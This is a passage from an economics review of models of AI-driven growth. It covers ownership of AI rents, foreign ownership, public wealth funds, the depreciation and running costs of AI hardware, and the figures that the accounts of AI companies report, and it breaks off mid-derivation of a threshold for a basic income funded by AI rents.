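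A separate experiment varies ownership by raising the fraction of rents that reaches households from zero to 60% in the adverse scenario. This increases long-run capital by 2.9% and consumption by 1.5%. The assumption about skills has a much larger effect. In the main version, automation makes it harder to move up to high-skilled work and easier to fall out of it. Reversing this assumption, with the same amount of automation, raises capital by 42% and consumption by 91%.

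The effect is small partly because there is little to own. The reported returns imply rents of only about 2% of output in the adverse scenario. In the productivity-led scenario, rents are negative after firms pay for automation, so households would be slightly worse off owning a larger share of them. Bayraktar also makes households very impatient, with a discount rate of 15%, to keep the computation stable. In the adverse scenario, capital earns less than 1%, so people save mainly as a precaution and would not save much more if the return rose slightly.

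The experiment also does not redistribute anything among households, since each receives rents in proportion to its existing wealth. It therefore tests how much income leaves the household sector, and provides little evidence about the effect of spreading ownership more evenly. The results for different households suggest that more even ownership would affect living standards. In the productivity-led scenario, average consumption rises by 18%, but low-skilled households with little wealth consume 17% less than they would without automation.

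Bayraktar also constructs a rough index of whether AI currently helps or harms US households. It adds the consumption that AI income supports and subtracts the pay that exposed workers lose. The index is −0.0036 per dollar of AI rents, which is slightly harmful. If equity were owned equally, it would be about +0.04. Both figures rest on assumed effects on pay, so they don't estimate what has happened. The index counts extra consumption as a benefit, whereas in the take-off model consumption out of capital income holds back growth. Broader ownership can therefore improve the index while raising the capability needed for take-off.

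### Foreign owners

When foreigners own the machines, some of the income from automation leaves the country. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (Bastani, Graetz and colleagues, 2026) calculates what this would do to public budgets in the European Union. In its main scenario, machines take over an additional 5% of all private-sector tasks and 2.5% of tasks in public services such as health care and education. Firms can rent as much capital as they want at a fixed world price. If residents own all the capital, output grows by 12% to 14%.

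EU governments tax labour income at about 37% and capital income at about 20%, so a shift in income from labour to capital slows tax revenue growth. The effect on the deficit depends on whether public services expand with demand or stay the same size, and on who finances the new capital.

| Who finances the new capital | Deficit if services follow demand | Deficit if services stay fixed |
|---|---|---|
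| Residents | +0.87 | −1.54 |
| Foreigners, taxed where they live | +2.9 | +2.9 |
| Foreigners, taxed where the capital is used | +0.8 | +0.2 |

The figures are changes, in percentage points of value added, with tax rates held constant. When foreigners finance the new capital, residents gain only through wages, which rise by 2.8%. Since wages are about 52% of value added, this adds roughly 1.5% of initial output to residents' income. Nearly all the remaining growth goes to foreign investors, who pay no European consumption tax on it and, in the second row, no European capital tax. Taxing capital income where firms use the capital recovers most of the loss. Bastani and colleagues hold the cost of capital fixed in that case, although foreign investors might demand a higher return to offset the tax.

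Foreign owners take most of the gains from the new machines, but Europe would not be better off without their capital, which keeps wages from falling. If the same automation takes place with no additional capital from anyone, wages fall by 9% to 10%, because displaced workers crowd into the remaining tasks while capital becomes more expensive.

Bastani and colleagues also consider AI rents, meaning profits above a normal return on capital. A shift from ordinary capital income to rents helps the budget only if governments tax rents more heavily, and harms it if they tax rents less. With a 30% tax on rents, each 1% of value added that shifted this way would reduce the deficit by about 0.1% of value added.

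Their model has no saving, so it cannot show whether foreign ownership prevents a take-off, but the take-off model gives a rough answer. In the European scenario, foreigners who finance all the new capital end up with about a fifth of capital income. If a fifth of capital income always left the country and none came back as investment, the take-off threshold would be 1.4 times as high. If foreign owners reinvested at the same rate as residents, the threshold would not change. With open capital markets, a country can grow on foreign saving alone, although it will then own little of what it produces.

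In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), a foreign company collects licence fees for AI used in the United Kingdom and reinvests them in British companies. Foreigners eventually own nearly 70% of the country's capital stock. In the American version, where the owners of the AI live in the country, the foreign share stays flat but domestic inequality is higher. A 5% wealth tax can reduce that inequality to about the level in the British version because the owners are residents.

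*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) models foreign ownership of AI separately from foreign ownership of physical capital, and notes that the same equations describe an economy partly controlled by autonomous AI. Inequality among residents is the same whether the income they don't receive goes to foreigners or to AI systems that keep it for themselves. But growth could differ greatly, because an AI system that consumed nothing might reinvest all of its income.

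### Public funds that reinvest and funds that pay out

A state could take part of the income from AI capital and distribute it to citizens. The effect of this policy on the take-off threshold depends on how much of the money the state or the recipients save. The table shows results from the take-off model, assuming that private owners save 22%, the state takes 33% of all capital income, and α = 1/3. The prices are for a machine that replaces a worker who earns $60,000 a year before adoption.

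| What happens to the state's 33% | Overall saving out of capital income | Take-off threshold m\*\* | Machine price needed for take-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fund reinvests 22%, recipients consume the rest | 22% | 0.33 (unchanged) | $136,000 |
| Fund pays out everything, recipients save 11% | 18.4% | 0.44 | $104,000 |
| Fund pays out everything, recipients consume it | 14.7% | 0.61 | $75,000 |
| Fund reinvests everything | 47.7% | 0.10 | $435,000 |

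In the third row, private owners keep 67% of their capital income, so the return on capital must be 1/0.67 ≈ 1.49 times as high for their saving to replace worn-out capital. The return is proportional to m^(2/3), so m\*\* rises by a factor of 1.49^1.5, or about 1.8. The adoption threshold rises by only 19% because capital income is a third of total income before firms adopt machine workers, so the tax removes a much smaller part of total saving.

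The fund that reinvests everything lowers the threshold most, but it pays citizens nothing until it changes its policy. The fund in the first row avoids this trade-off between growth and transfers because it saves the same fraction as the owners it replaced, and citizens consume what those owners would have consumed.

These results assume that the state's claim covers new capital as well as old. A fund could instead own a fixed amount of capital, spend just enough to replace what wears out, and pay out the rest. Its capital would stay constant while private owners' capital grew, so the fund wouldn't raise the take-off threshold, but citizens' share of the economy would shrink.

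At m = 0.5, for example, a fund with capital of 100 could pay out 27.7 a year indefinitely. If it reinvested 22% of its income, it would pay out only 26.0 at first, but the payment would grow by 1.7% a year, passing 27.7 in less than four years and reaching 62 after 50 years. If a fund started with a third of the nation's capital and never grew, its share would fall to less than a fifth over the same 50 years.

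Taxing capital can also raise the capability needed for lasting growth, an effect that models with fixed saving rates leave out. If people plan ahead and require a 4% return after depreciation and tax, a 33% tax on returns net of depreciation means capital must earn 6% before tax. By the earlier formulas, with 5.6% depreciation, this raises the capability needed by 32%. A fund that only owns existing shares does not have this effect, because other investors keep the full return on anything new they build.

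The state still has to acquire the shares. If it buys them with a tax on wages, the take-off threshold in the fixed-saving model does not rise, because that threshold depends only on saving out of capital income. But workers then pay for the fund before they benefit from it, possibly while machines are pushing their wages down.

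## What does faster depreciation do?

No matter who owns the machines, part of each year's saving has to replace those that wear out, and only the rest adds to the capital stock. The examples so far assume that 5.6% of all capital wears out each year. That rate is for the whole US economy, including buildings that last for decades, whereas AI runs on servers that companies expect to keep for about five or six years.

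With a saving rate of 22% and δ at 5.6%, each unit of capital in the take-off model must produce 0.255 units of output a year for growth to continue. If δ rises to 15%, it must produce 0.68 units, or 2.7 times as much. Output per unit of capital rises only with m^(2/3), so m must rise about 4.4-fold, from 0.33 to 1.46. In general, m\*\* is proportional to δ^(1/(1−α)).

At the original wages, a machine that replaces a $60,000 worker would then have to cost less than $31,000 for growth to sustain itself, instead of $136,000. The adoption threshold rises by the same factor, because an economy whose equipment wears out faster ends up with less of it and pays lower wages. (Nayebi's transfer threshold moves the other way and falls when δ rises.)

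### When only the machines wear out quickly

In that calculation, lorries and warehouses wear out as fast as servers. If instead only machine workers depreciate at 15% a year and equipment still depreciates at 5.6%, owners compare returns after depreciation. Before adoption, equipment earns 8.5%, or 2.9% after depreciation. A machine worker must earn 17.9% before depreciation to match that, so the adoption threshold roughly doubles.

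After adoption, owners divide their capital between equipment, E, and machine workers, N, so that both earn the same return after wear:

αY/E − δ_E = (1 − α)Y/N − δ_N

Growth continues if saving covers the wear of both:

sY > δ_E·E + δ_N·N

Solving the two conditions together gives the figures below, which extend Trammell and Korinek's model. If a constant share of machines fails each year, that share is 17% when machines last six years on average and 33% when they last three.

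| Yearly loss of machine workers | m\* | m\*\* | Machine price needed for take-off | m\*\* if all capital wears this fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6% | 0.06 | 0.33 | $136,000 | 0.33 |
| 15% | 0.14 | 0.98 | $46,000 | 1.46 |
| 17% (six-year life) | 0.15 | 1.12 | $41,000 | 1.71 |
| 33% (three-year life) | 0.27 | 2.68 | $17,000 | 4.85 |

At 15% depreciation, the take-off threshold rises by a factor of 2.9 instead of 4.4, because more than a third of the capital still wears out slowly. Take-off now requires 7.3 times the capability that adoption does, compared with 5.2 times when all capital wears out at the same rate. Short-lived machines therefore widen the range of capability over which firms buy machine workers but growth still levels off.

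Depreciation matters less if households plan their saving, because they save more when the gross return rises. If they require a 4% return after depreciation, capital must earn 9.6% before depreciation when the depreciation rate δ is 5.6%, and 19% when δ is 15%. This increase in δ multiplies the take-off threshold by 2.8 if it applies to all capital, and by 2.0 if it applies only to machines.

### Wear, obsolescence and accounting life

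"Depreciation" can mean physical wear, obsolescence or an entry in company accounts. Wear reduces the work a machine can do. Obsolescence reduces the value of that work, usually because newer machines do it more cheaply. In accounts, depreciation spreads the purchase cost over a number of years, called the accounting life. In *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, Rajgopal (2026) gives the example of a $40,000 chip, which adds $10,000 a year to reported expenses over four years or $5,000 a year over eight. The longer life raises reported profit even though the chip is the same.

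For example, Microsoft extended the assumed life of its data centres and offices from 15 to 25 years in July 2026, CFO Dive reported. According to BTW Media, the new estimate means that Microsoft will count fewer of its future leases as capital spending. This lowers its reported capital spending for 2026 from about $190 billion to about $175 billion.

The take-off condition depends on how much real saving is needed to maintain the same capacity, so a machine's accounting life doesn't affect it. Physical wear directly affects the saving needed. The effect of obsolescence is less clear, because whatever makes an old machine less valuable also makes its replacement cheaper.

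### What a machine has to earn

Economists combine interest, wear and falling prices in the user cost of capital, the yearly rental that just makes a machine worth owning. Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026), in *Is Software Eating the World?*, apply the idea, which they trace to Dale Jorgenson's work in 1963, to AI:

required rental = P(i + δ + π)

P is the price of a new machine, i is the interest rate after inflation, δ is physical wear, and π is the rate at which the price of an equally good machine falls relative to other prices. (The main equation in the draft subtracts π, which conflicts with its own definition of π and with the version in a footnote.)

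Suppose a machine costs $100,000, interest is 4% a year and wear is 6% a year. If the price of new machines is stable, the owner must earn about $10,000 a year from the machine to break even. If the price falls by 20% a year, the owner must earn about $30,000 in the first year, because next year's competitors will pay only $80,000 for the same machine.

The required rental then falls with the price, to $24,000 after one year and just under $10,000 after five. So the prospect of cheaper machines discourages investment at first, but within about five years machine work costs less than it would have at stable prices.

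### Why cheaper machines offset part of the loss

A company that owns 100 of these machines starts with $10 million of capital. Over the year, six machines wear out and the price falls to $80,000, so the other 94 are worth $7.5 million, a loss of 25%. Buying six new machines restores full capacity for $480,000. If the price had stayed at $100,000 and 25 machines had worn out, the company would have lost the same amount, but restoring capacity would have cost $2.5 million.

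Trammell and Korinek measure m per unit of cost, so cheaper machines raise m. It would therefore be wrong to put the 25% loss into δ in the take-off condition and hold m constant, because that would count the owner's loss from falling prices but ignore that each unit of saving now buys more capacity.

The offset is incomplete when obsolescence retires machines that still work. A data centre with limited space or electricity may remove working chips to make room for better ones. Working chips may also be retired when software stops supporting them. Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, notes that CUDA, the software for programming Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), dropped support for the Volta generation in August 2025, eight years after those chips came out. Some saving must then go towards replacing capacity that had not worn out, although the replacements can do more.

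### How long AI hardware lasts

Physical wear appears to be slow. At the Delta computing cluster in the United States, operators replaced four of 448 Nvidia A100 chips over 895 days and two of 608 newer H100s over 146 days. Zeoli calculates annual replacement rates of 0.36% for the A100s and 0.82% for the H100s. The H100 rate is based on two failures in under five months, so it is weak evidence about chips that are several years old.

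Critics often quote a much higher failure rate of about 9%, from Meta's training of Llama 3. Zeoli explains that Meta counted faults that interrupted training, and that a restart fixes most memory errors without a new chip. Cloud companies have also kept offering chips long after launch. Google withdrew its last P100s nine years after launch, and Microsoft withdrew the V100 after eight. But the companies may have installed many of those chips well after launch, so the chips could have been several years younger.

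Official statistics give broader rates that include obsolescence. *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard* calculates from US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) data that depreciation in 2024 was 24.4% of the remaining value of intellectual property, 13.7% for equipment and 2.8% for structures. Intellectual property includes software, research and artistic works, while equipment includes both computers and much longer-lived machinery.

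These rates are only a rough guide to how fast AI chips depreciate. The Bureau of Labor Statistics notes that the BEA's rates come from studies done over many decades, and that new technology shortens the service lives of some assets and lengthens those of others.

Company accounts are more specific. Alphabet generally depreciates servers and network equipment over six years. Hudson Labs reports a range of two to six years for Microsoft. In January 2025 two companies changed their estimates in opposite directions:

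- Meta (2025) raised the life of certain servers and network assets to 5.5 years and expected this to cut its depreciation for 2025 by about $2.9 billion.
- Amazon (2026) cut the life of some equipment from six years to five because of the pace of AI development, which added $1.4 billion to its depreciation for 2025. It had raised the life of its servers from five years to six only a year earlier.

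Most of the recent changes have lengthened the assumed life of equipment, as Meta's did. Hudson Labs lists seven companies that disclosed new useful lives for servers or similar equipment, and only Amazon shortened them.

Rental and resale prices could provide a check that doesn't depend on managers' estimates, but they are hard to interpret. MBI Deep Dives' *Why I don't worry (as much) about big tech's depreciation schedule* (2025) quotes a critic, Rihard Jarc, who accepts that customers still rent H100s three years after their launch but attributes this partly to two clients with enormous demand. If supply caught up, the same chips might earn much less. Rajgopal adds that few used AI chips change hands, so shortages and gluts can move resale prices sharply.

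### Are companies assuming lives that are too long?

The investor Michael Burry estimates that the largest technology companies will understate depreciation by about $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. According to the National Law Review, his figure assumes that companies replace their computing hardware every two or three years. Princeton CITP's *Lifespan of AI Chips* assumes one to three years and calls longer depreciation schedules an accounting subsidy, because they let large companies report lower costs than they have.

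Fortune (2026) puts AI capital spending at $650 billion for the year, about 2% of US GDP, up from $250 billion in 2024. It also reports an argument that comparisons with earlier industrial booms mislead investors, because steel mills and railway tracks depreciated over 40 to 45 years.

Nvidia replied that its customers depreciate chips over four to six years because that is how long the chips stay useful. SiliconANGLE expects chips to move from training the most advanced models to less demanding work, which would let them earn revenue for longer. It also expects faster product cycles to shorten typical depreciation schedules from six years to five. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in November 2026 that better software can keep old hardware productive for longer.

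Cooper (2026), in *Hyperscaler depreciation*, defends the companies' estimates on other grounds. Accounting rules define useful life as the time a particular company expects to keep an asset, so two companies can properly use different lives for the same chip. Resale value also makes their annual depreciation charges differ less than the useful lives do. Suppose one company sells a $40,000 chip after three years for $16,000, while another keeps it for six years until it is worthless. The first should charge $8,000 a year and the second about $6,700.

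Cooper also argues that a company that assumes too long a life for its equipment must later raise its depreciation or report a loss when it retires the equipment early, which reveals the mistake. Amazon recorded about $920 million of charges for retiring equipment early, alongside its change in assumed equipment lives. The risk of having to make such corrections gives managers a reason to be realistic, but a correction may come years after investors have relied on the higher profits.

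Cooper nevertheless thinks that early depreciation on AI infrastructure may be too low, because US accounting standards, unlike international ones, do not require companies to depreciate each major part of an asset over its own life. Zeoli reaches a similar conclusion because a GPU earns most of its income early, but straight-line accounting charges the same depreciation every year, so profits look too high while most of the chips are new.

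The two sides are partly discussing different things, physical wear and earning power. The failure data make it unlikely that most chips physically wear out within three years, but a chip that still works may earn very little. Rajgopal points out that a short replacement cycle does not prove that the old chips have lost their value, since a company may buy new ones and keep using the old ones. The evidence for slow wear is therefore fairly good, but how fast chips lose earning power remains uncertain.

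Shortening the hardware life from six years to three changes the take-off threshold by about a factor of two. Princeton CITP cites a McKinsey projection that 60% of AI infrastructure spending will go to computing hardware, 25% to power and cooling and 15% to construction. Suppose machine capital has the same composition. The Amazon filing reproduced by edgar.tools (2026) suggests asset lives of about 12 years for heavy equipment and up to 40 for buildings.

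If chips last six years, machine capital depreciates by about 12.5% a year, and the take-off threshold is 2.4 times its level at 5.6% depreciation. If they last three years, depreciation is 22.5%, and the threshold is 4.8 times its level at 5.6%. The 4.8 figure applies only if the chips stop contributing to output after three years. If companies replace them because new ones do the same work for less money, the threshold rises by less.

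Wrong accounting assumptions about how long assets last could still affect growth by changing what investors believe. If the assumed lives are too long, recorded depreciation is too low and AI looks more profitable than it is. This kind of mistake starts the boom in Caballero's model.

### What a single depreciation rate hides

Trammell and Korinek, Nayebi, Caballero, and Korinek and Suh each apply one depreciation rate to all capital, which leaves out the effect of changes in the mix of capital. In the earlier example, machine workers depreciate by 15% a year and make up 62% of capital at the take-off threshold. The economy's average depreciation rate has by then doubled to 11.5%, although no type of asset depreciates faster than before. Amazon's accounts show a shift of this kind, with servers and network equipment rising from 29% to 32% of the original cost of its property and equipment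 during 2025.

A small error in the depreciation rate can matter. Korinek and Suh's fully automated economy grows by 1% a year if households save 22% of income and depreciation is 10%. With depreciation of 11%, it would not grow at all. If households planned their saving instead, the same change would only reduce growth from 18% to 17.5%.

In Bayraktar's model, the depreciation rate rises with automation, from 6% with none to about 18% in the adverse scenario, where the automation index is near one half. The increase represents old capital that automation makes obsolete, and Bayraktar presents the size of the increase as an assumption for the scenario, not an estimate. But the model applies the higher rate to all capital permanently, so even after the capital that predates automation is gone, its replacements keep losing value at the same pace. The price of new capital is also fixed, so obsolescence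 never makes replacement cheaper. Automation raises productivity by about 9% in this scenario, but the calculation probably still overstates how much obsolescence reduces the capital stock.

In Edhan and Hellman's model, physical capital and artificial labour can depreciate at different rates. *GATE* separates computing from other capital, and hardware research in the model increases the capacity that each later dollar of computing investment buys.

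## How do running costs enter?

Even a machine that never wore out would need electricity, maintenance and people to look after it. These running costs come out of the machine's income before anyone decides how much to save, whereas the money to replace worn-out machines comes out of saving. In the take-off model, people save 22% of their income, so a one-percentage-point rise in depreciation raises the return on capital needed for take-off by 4.5 points, compared with only one point if running costs rise by 1% of the value of the capital.

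Economists have modelled running costs as a fixed share of machine income, as a cost that rises with the extent of automation, and as part of the cost of each task. These choices lead to different thresholds.

### A fixed share of income

Nayebi assumes that running costs are a constant fraction, c, of the gross income from AI. These costs include energy, safety work, compliance and inference (running a trained model to answer requests).

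Trammell and Korinek's model has no running costs, so the thresholds below come from extending it. The simplest extension applies c to all capital income and supposes that the money buys things the economy uses up. Once machines do nearly all the work, nearly all income goes to capital. People then save a fraction s of what is left after running costs, and growth continues if

s(1 − c)·A·α^α·(1 − α)^(1−α)·m^(1−α) > δ

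To make up for the factor 1 − c, the take-off threshold m\*\* must rise by a factor of

(1 − c)^(−1/(1−α))

With α = 1/3 and Nayebi's central value of c, 0.6, m\*\* rises about fourfold, from 0.33 to 1.32. The increase gets steeper as c grows, from a factor of 1.4 when c is 0.2 to 2.2 when c is 0.4 and 11 when c is 0.8. These factors are the same for households that plan their saving, because they also need a particular return after costs.

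The adoption threshold, m\*, rises by only 40%. As with a tax on capital income, the effect is smaller because capital earns only a third of all income before adoption.

This version is harsh because it also takes away 60% of the income from warehouses and lorries. If only machine workers have running costs, a machine worker that loses 60% of its earnings is worth as much to its owner as one with no running costs and 40% of the productivity. Both thresholds are then multiplied by 1/(1 − c), which is 2.5 when c = 0.6.

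In Nayebi's own model, the running cost c has no effect on growth. It reduces the state's revenue from AI but doesn't appear in the accumulation rule, where people save a fraction of total output. This is consistent if running costs are payments to other people, who save as much as everyone else, but not if running costs use up output.

### A cost that rises with automation

In Bayraktar's model, automation uses up real goods each year, in an amount that depends on how far firms have automated:

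φa + (κ/2)a²

Here *a* is an index of automation between 0 and 1, φ is 0.01 and κ is 0.52. Automating the first half of the range costs 0.07 units of output a year, and the second half costs another 0.20. The second half might cost more because firms automate the easiest work first.

In the adverse scenario, these parameters imply a cost of about 6% of output, or roughly two-thirds of the value of the work that machines take over. This helps to explain why automation produces so little income to share. But Bayraktar chose the two parameters so that firms would automate about halfway, so the size of the cost is not evidence about real machines.

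The cost depends only on the extent of automation, so it is the same in an economy of any size. In the take-off model, it would shrink towards zero as a share of output. It could keep a small economy from starting to grow, but it wouldn't change m\*\*. If the cost per unit of output rose with automation instead, it would work like a rising c. Take-off would then depend on c's value at full automation, which nobody can observe yet.

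### A cost per task

*Catch-up growth after AI* (Latham-Proença, 2026) builds on Zeira's idea that firms automate a task once a machine can do it more cheaply than a person. The machine's cost per task is its yearly rental divided by the work it does in a year, and any running costs would add to the rental. The person's cost per task is the wage divided by the work done. An accountant in Malawi may earn a thirtieth of what one in Seattle earns, but also handles fewer accounts, so the gap in cost per account is much smaller than the gap in wages.

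Latham-Proença assumes that machine costs fall at a steady rate and that tasks differ in difficulty. A running cost therefore affects when a firm automates a task, but not whether it does. If machine costs halve every three years, a running cost that multiplies the cost of a task by 2.5 delays automation by about four years.

Running costs can still limit growth once machines do everything. Growth in this model is then s·q − δ, where s is the investment share, q is the gross yearly output of a unit of machine capital, and δ is the depreciation rate. The formula has no term for running costs. In one of Latham-Proença's examples, an investment share of 25%, depreciation of 5% and a q of 0.92 give growth of 18%. If running the machines used up 60% of their output, growth would be 4.2%.

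A fixed yearly running cost per machine has a different effect from a cost set as a fixed share of income. Suppose each machine worker costs 10% of its purchase price to run for a year. In the take-off model, the return a machine must earn, before deducting running costs, rises from 8.5% to 18.5% for adoption and from 25.5% to 35.5% for take-off. The adoption threshold more than doubles, while the take-off threshold rises by only 39%, because the same 10 percentage points are added to a higher starting return. The table compares the cases, with prices for a machine that replaces a worker paid $60,000 at the original wages.

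| Running cost | m\* | m\*\* | Machine price needed for take-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.06 | 0.33 | $136,000 |
| 60% of all capital income | 0.09 | 1.32 | $34,000 |
| 60% of machine workers' income | 0.16 | 0.83 | $54,000 |
| 10% of a machine worker's purchase price each year | 0.14 | 0.46 | $98,000 |

Part of the cost of AI is the wages of the workers who produce it. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) models this. Some of these workers do jobs that AI can take over, while others, such as software architects, do not. If the two groups are equally numerous and equally important in production, firms start to use AI when one hour of work from each group produces enough AI to replace two hours of work. When those same two hours produce enough to replace about 3.5 hours, AI has displaced all the replaceable workers from making final goods, and they produce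 AI instead.

During this transition, the wages of workers who can't be replaced rise faster than GDP, so this part of AI's cost grows as AI improves. If every machine always needed some human attention, that labour would be one of Jones and Tonetti's weak links, and there would be no take-off threshold.

### Where the money goes

The fourfold rise in m\*\* depends on the assumption that running costs use up output. But much of what an AI company spends is income for the owners of other companies, who may save it.

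Suppose an AI company sells $100 of services. It pays $60 to a cloud company and $10 to its staff, and keeps $30. The cloud company spends $9 of its $60 on electricity and $3 on staff, which leaves $48 for its chips, buildings and profit. The power company spends $4 of its $9 on fuel and keeps $5. The AI company's costs are 70% of its revenue, but the owners of the three companies together receive $83 of the $100. If the workers and fuel suppliers saved nothing, m\*\* would rise by a factor of 1.3. Setting c to the AI company's 70% would instead give a factor of 6.1.

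According to capefearadvisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, about 81% of OpenAI's cost of revenue in 2025 went to Microsoft. Some of that money paid for electricity and staff, some paid for the use of Microsoft's chips and buildings, and some may have been profit. The part that covers chip depreciation is already in the take-off condition as δ, so including it in the running cost c would count it twice.

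High AI prices can also look like high running costs. Jackson and Kanik find that a monopoly supplier would charge more and slow AI adoption. The markup is a cost to a firm choosing between a worker and a machine, but for the whole economy it is profit, which the supplier's owners can reinvest.

GDP already excludes purchased inputs. In the example, the three companies' sales add up to $169, but the services add only $100 to GDP if all the fuel is domestic. National accountants subtract the electricity bill from the cloud company's contribution and count it as the power company's output. If Y in a growth model stands for GDP, subtracting the bill again is a mistake. The cost of electricity already lowers output per unit of capital, because the power stations are part of the capital stock. A separate c is appropriate only if Y is the gross output of machines, before deducting whatever they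 use up.

Renting makes it even harder to separate investment from running costs. A company that buys servers records an investment, while one that rents the same servers through the cloud records a running cost. Bontadini and colleagues point out that national accounts generally treat cloud spending as a purchase of services, although part of it pays for the use of capital. A shift from owning to renting would therefore raise recorded running costs even if the same chips used the same electricity.

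Training is closer to an investment than a running cost, because a company pays for it once and then uses the model many times. Edhan and Hellman count improvements in AI capability among the investments that automation requires. Nayebi defines c as operating and compliance costs but elsewhere describes it as training and safety costs.

Whether training counts as a running cost or an investment affects both c and the saving rate. An AI business with an income of $100 might spend $40 on running its machines, $30 on training and $10 on new hardware, while its owners consume the other $20. If training is a running cost, c is 70% and the owners save a third of what remains. If training is an investment, c is 40% and they save two-thirds. When the trained model is worthless after a year, both methods give the same growth in capital, because $30 of the saving only replaces the model. When the model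 stays useful for longer, counting training as a running cost understates how much capital the business is building.

### When the same work keeps getting cheaper

A constant c is a strong assumption when costs are falling quickly. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Epoch AI, September 2026) estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. On one test of PhD-level science, the cost of scoring 75% fell 750-fold in less than 18 months, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents.

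The rate of decline depends heavily on the benchmark. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates by Erol and colleagues of a 24.5-fold yearly fall on one mathematics test and a 3.2-fold fall on another.

Suppose a piece of AI work sells for $100 and costs $60 to run, so c is 60%. If the running cost falls 13-fold to $4.60 and the price stays at $100, c falls below 5%, and m\*\* is only 7% higher than it would be without running costs. For c to stay at 60%, the price must also fall 13-fold, which could happen if AI companies compete strongly. But if the price of AI work follows the wage of the people it replaces, c will fall as running costs fall.

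Epoch AI's estimate gives a reason to expect c to change, but it doesn't give a value for c, which also depends on what the work sells for. Not all of the fall belongs in c, because some of it comes from chips that do more work for their price, which raises m. Raising m and also lowering c by the full 13-fold would count the same improvement twice.

Total spending on compute can rise while each unit of work gets cheaper. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) reports that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. If the 13-fold fall in price applied to everything Anthropic runs, four times the spending would buy 52 times as much work of a given standard. Falling prices alone could explain that increase if every 1% cut in price raised use by about 1.5%, though better models and new customers must also have contributed.

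Higher total spending does not imply a higher c either. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 12 times what it was a year earlier. If its compute spending grew fourfold over the same period, that spending would have fallen by about two-thirds relative to revenue.

### What company accounts show about c

Company accounts are the most obvious source for c, but they give very different values depending on which costs one includes. The table uses results for 2026, and its last column is calculated from the reported figures.

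| Company and quarter | Costs included | Costs as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, third quarter | All operating costs except stock pay | 209% |
| Anthropic, third quarter | All operating costs | 103% |
| Anthropic, third quarter | All operating costs except stock pay and donation charges | 85% |
| Anthropic, third quarter | Compute and infrastructure | 59% |
| Anthropic, second quarter | Estimated cost of revenue | 56% |

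Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, reports revenue of $10 billion, and Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, puts the operating loss at $10.9 billion. Together they imply costs of $20.9 billion, more than twice revenue. That ratio can't be used as the value of c, because machines can't keep using up more than they earn. Investors are paying the difference, partly in the hope of future products, so some of the loss is closer to investment than to a running cost.

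The loss also leaves out $2.6 billion of stock-based pay, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), a Chinese report based on the *Wall Street Journal*'s coverage. The report adds that an operating loss differs from cash spent. The loss fell from 150% of revenue in the second quarter to 109% in the third, so OpenAI's cost ratio is far from constant.

Anthropic's figures are more reliable because they come from a securities filing, although the quarterly accounts are unaudited. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, gives the company's revenue as $16,956 million. Its operating costs include $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations, which are unrelated to running machines. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that without those charges and stock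 pay, Anthropic's profit was 15% of revenue, down from 19% in the second quarter.

The main reason for the decline was $5.0 billion of compute that Anthropic rented at short notice, at much higher prices than it pays under its long-term contracts. A chip uses the same electricity under either kind of contract, so the higher price raises Anthropic's costs without raising the resources that AI uses up. The extra money goes to whoever rents out the chips.

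Anthropic has also committed to spend about $895 billion, almost all of it on compute and infrastructure. This total covers many future years, so dividing it by current revenue would not give a useful estimate of c. The plan includes replacing short-term rentals with dedicated infrastructure, which could reduce Anthropic's reported costs considerably with little change in the energy its models need.

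The compute figure of 59% is close to Nayebi's 0.6 but gives it little support. The nearly $10 billion that Epoch AI reports includes rent for chips, which is income for the chips' owners. The total also combines spending on machines that serve customers with spending on machines that train new models.

The last row starts from PitchBook's (2026) estimate that Anthropic's gross margin was about 44% in the second quarter. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing a service. Those costs should exclude most research spending. Gross margin is useful for judging whether selling AI is profitable, but the other 56% of revenue still includes other companies' capital income. PitchBook also made the estimate from compute data before the filing became public.

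OpenAI and Anthropic are difficult to compare because they define revenue differently. 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026) explains that Anthropic counts the full value of sales made through cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some of them. Suppose a customer pays $100, the cloud partner keeps $20, and providing the service costs $40. A company that counts the whole sale reports costs of $60, or 60% of revenue, because it includes the partner's $20 as a cost. A company that counts only its own $80 reports costs of $40, or 50%.

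Most of these ratios probably overstate the resources that AI uses up, because they include suppliers' profits, payments for capital and some training. But they omit customers' costs, since customers may have to check the output, correct mistakes and reorganise their work. Bontadini and colleagues argue that firms need to reorganise before AI becomes fully productive, and that national accounts record much of the spending on this as a current expense, although its benefits last for years. To estimate c for the whole economy, researchers would have to include the checking and correcting, treat the reorganisation as investment, and trace each payment between companies until it became either someone's income or a resource used up.

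## How capable must AI be to fund a public transfer?

Running costs also limit what a state can collect from machines. *An AI Capability Threshold for Rent-Funded Universal Basic Income* (Nayebi, 2025), the first version of *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?*, derives the transfer threshold, γ\*, for a basic income worth 11% of GDP. The paper puts the US threshold at five to six times the productivity of automation before AI. However, its central result requires capital owners to earn almost twice the economy's total output.

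### From capital income to a threshold

The model starts from the earlier task-based production function, in a form developed by Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. Machines do a share β of tasks, and ρ is negative because tasks are complements:

Y = A(β^(1−ρ)·K^ρ + (1 − β)^(1−ρ)·L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Nayebi adds AI capability, γ, by multiplying β in the first term and leaving the second term alone:

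Y = A((γβ)^(1−ρ)·K^ρ + (1 − β)^(1−ρ)·L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Automation before AI corresponds to γ = 1. Capital's share of income is then

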